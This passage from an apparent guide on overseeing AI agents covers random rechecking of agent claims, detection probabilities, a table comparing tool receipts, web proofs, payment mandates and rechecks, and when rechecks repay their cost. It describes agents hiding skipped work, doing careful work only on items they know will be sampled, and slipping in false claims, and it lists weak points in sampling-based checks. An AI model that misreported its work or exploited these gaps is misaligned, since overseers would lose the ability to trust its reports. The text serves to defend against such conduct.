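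She should draw the sample from the pile of contracts, not from the agent's report. If the agent skips some contracts and doesn't mention them, a sample drawn from the report will never include them. She should also choose the sample after the agent has finished, because an agent that knew it in advance could do those contracts carefully and neglect the others.

The formula also assumes that she picks claims one at a time. If she instead rechecks one randomly chosen chapter out of ten, and all 20 false claims are in a single chapter, her chance of catching any of them falls back to 10%.

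The formula's most important assumption is that a recheck always exposes a false claim. If it does so only 80% of the time, the effective value of *p* drops from 10% to 8%, and the chance of catching one of 20 false claims drops from 88% to 81%. If the overseer repeats the scooter company's original search with the same tool, she will get the same 100 complaints and miss the error, even if she rechecks every claim this way. She has to use a different method, such as searching for every complaint that mentions the K4. She should also rerun a program's tests on a machine she controls, because the cuckoo attack shows that a correct answer can come from the wrong machine.

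Sampling is better at detecting repeated falsehoods than a single one. If an agent puts one false claim in each of 20 reports, an overseer who rechecks 10% of claims has an 88% chance of catching at least one. But a person relying on any one of those reports has only a 10% chance of being warned before acting on it.

### The defences and the five questions

| Defence | What did the checker test? | Who wrote the content? | Which subject? | Who carried the request and the answer? | Does the conclusion follow? |
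|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool receipt | Partly answered: it records the call, not whether it was the right one | Not answered | Partly: it identifies the tool and the query | Answered, if the signer is trustworthy | Partly: it exposes wrong counts and facts |
| Web proof | Not answered | Partly: it identifies the website, not the author | Partly: the agent may hide details such as whose account it is | Answered, if the notary is trustworthy | Not answered |
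| Payment mandate | Partly: it covers the user's consent, not the seller's honesty | Partly: it shows who signed, but the agent drafted the terms | Partly: it names the shop, not the people behind it | Answered, if the keys and the approval screen are secure | Not answered |
| Random recheck | Answered: the overseer chooses the test | Answered, if the overseer finds out who wrote the source | Answered, if the overseer picks the item | Answered: the overseer does both | Only for claims in the sample |

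### When a recheck is worth its cost

An overseer can answer the most questions by rechecking, but it also takes the most time. If she rechecks everything, she may spend longer than it would have taken to do the work herself, as the Reddit user who "babysits" his agent found.

Suppose 2% of claims of a certain kind are false, and a recheck costs $5 in staff time and always exposes a false claim. The overseer then spends an average of $250 for each false claim she catches. Rechecking is worthwhile if missing a false claim would cost more than that. A wrong address on a mailing list would cost far less, but a missed brake fault could kill someone.

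The overseer should therefore recheck every claim on which a serious decision depends, using a method different from the agent's, and sample the rest. If she instead rechecked 10% of all claims, a false statement about the brakes would get through nine times out of ten. An agent might become careless about minor claims that people rarely check, but those errors cost less, and the sample should eventually show how common they are. If 3 of the first 60 rechecked claims turn out to be false, her best estimate of the error rate rises from 2% to 5%, and rechecking becomes worthwhile for any claim whose falsehood would cost more than $100.

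Receipts can save the overseer time, because software can compare every claim with a receipt in milliseconds. The overseer can then spend more time judging whether the agent searched in the right place and ran the right tests.
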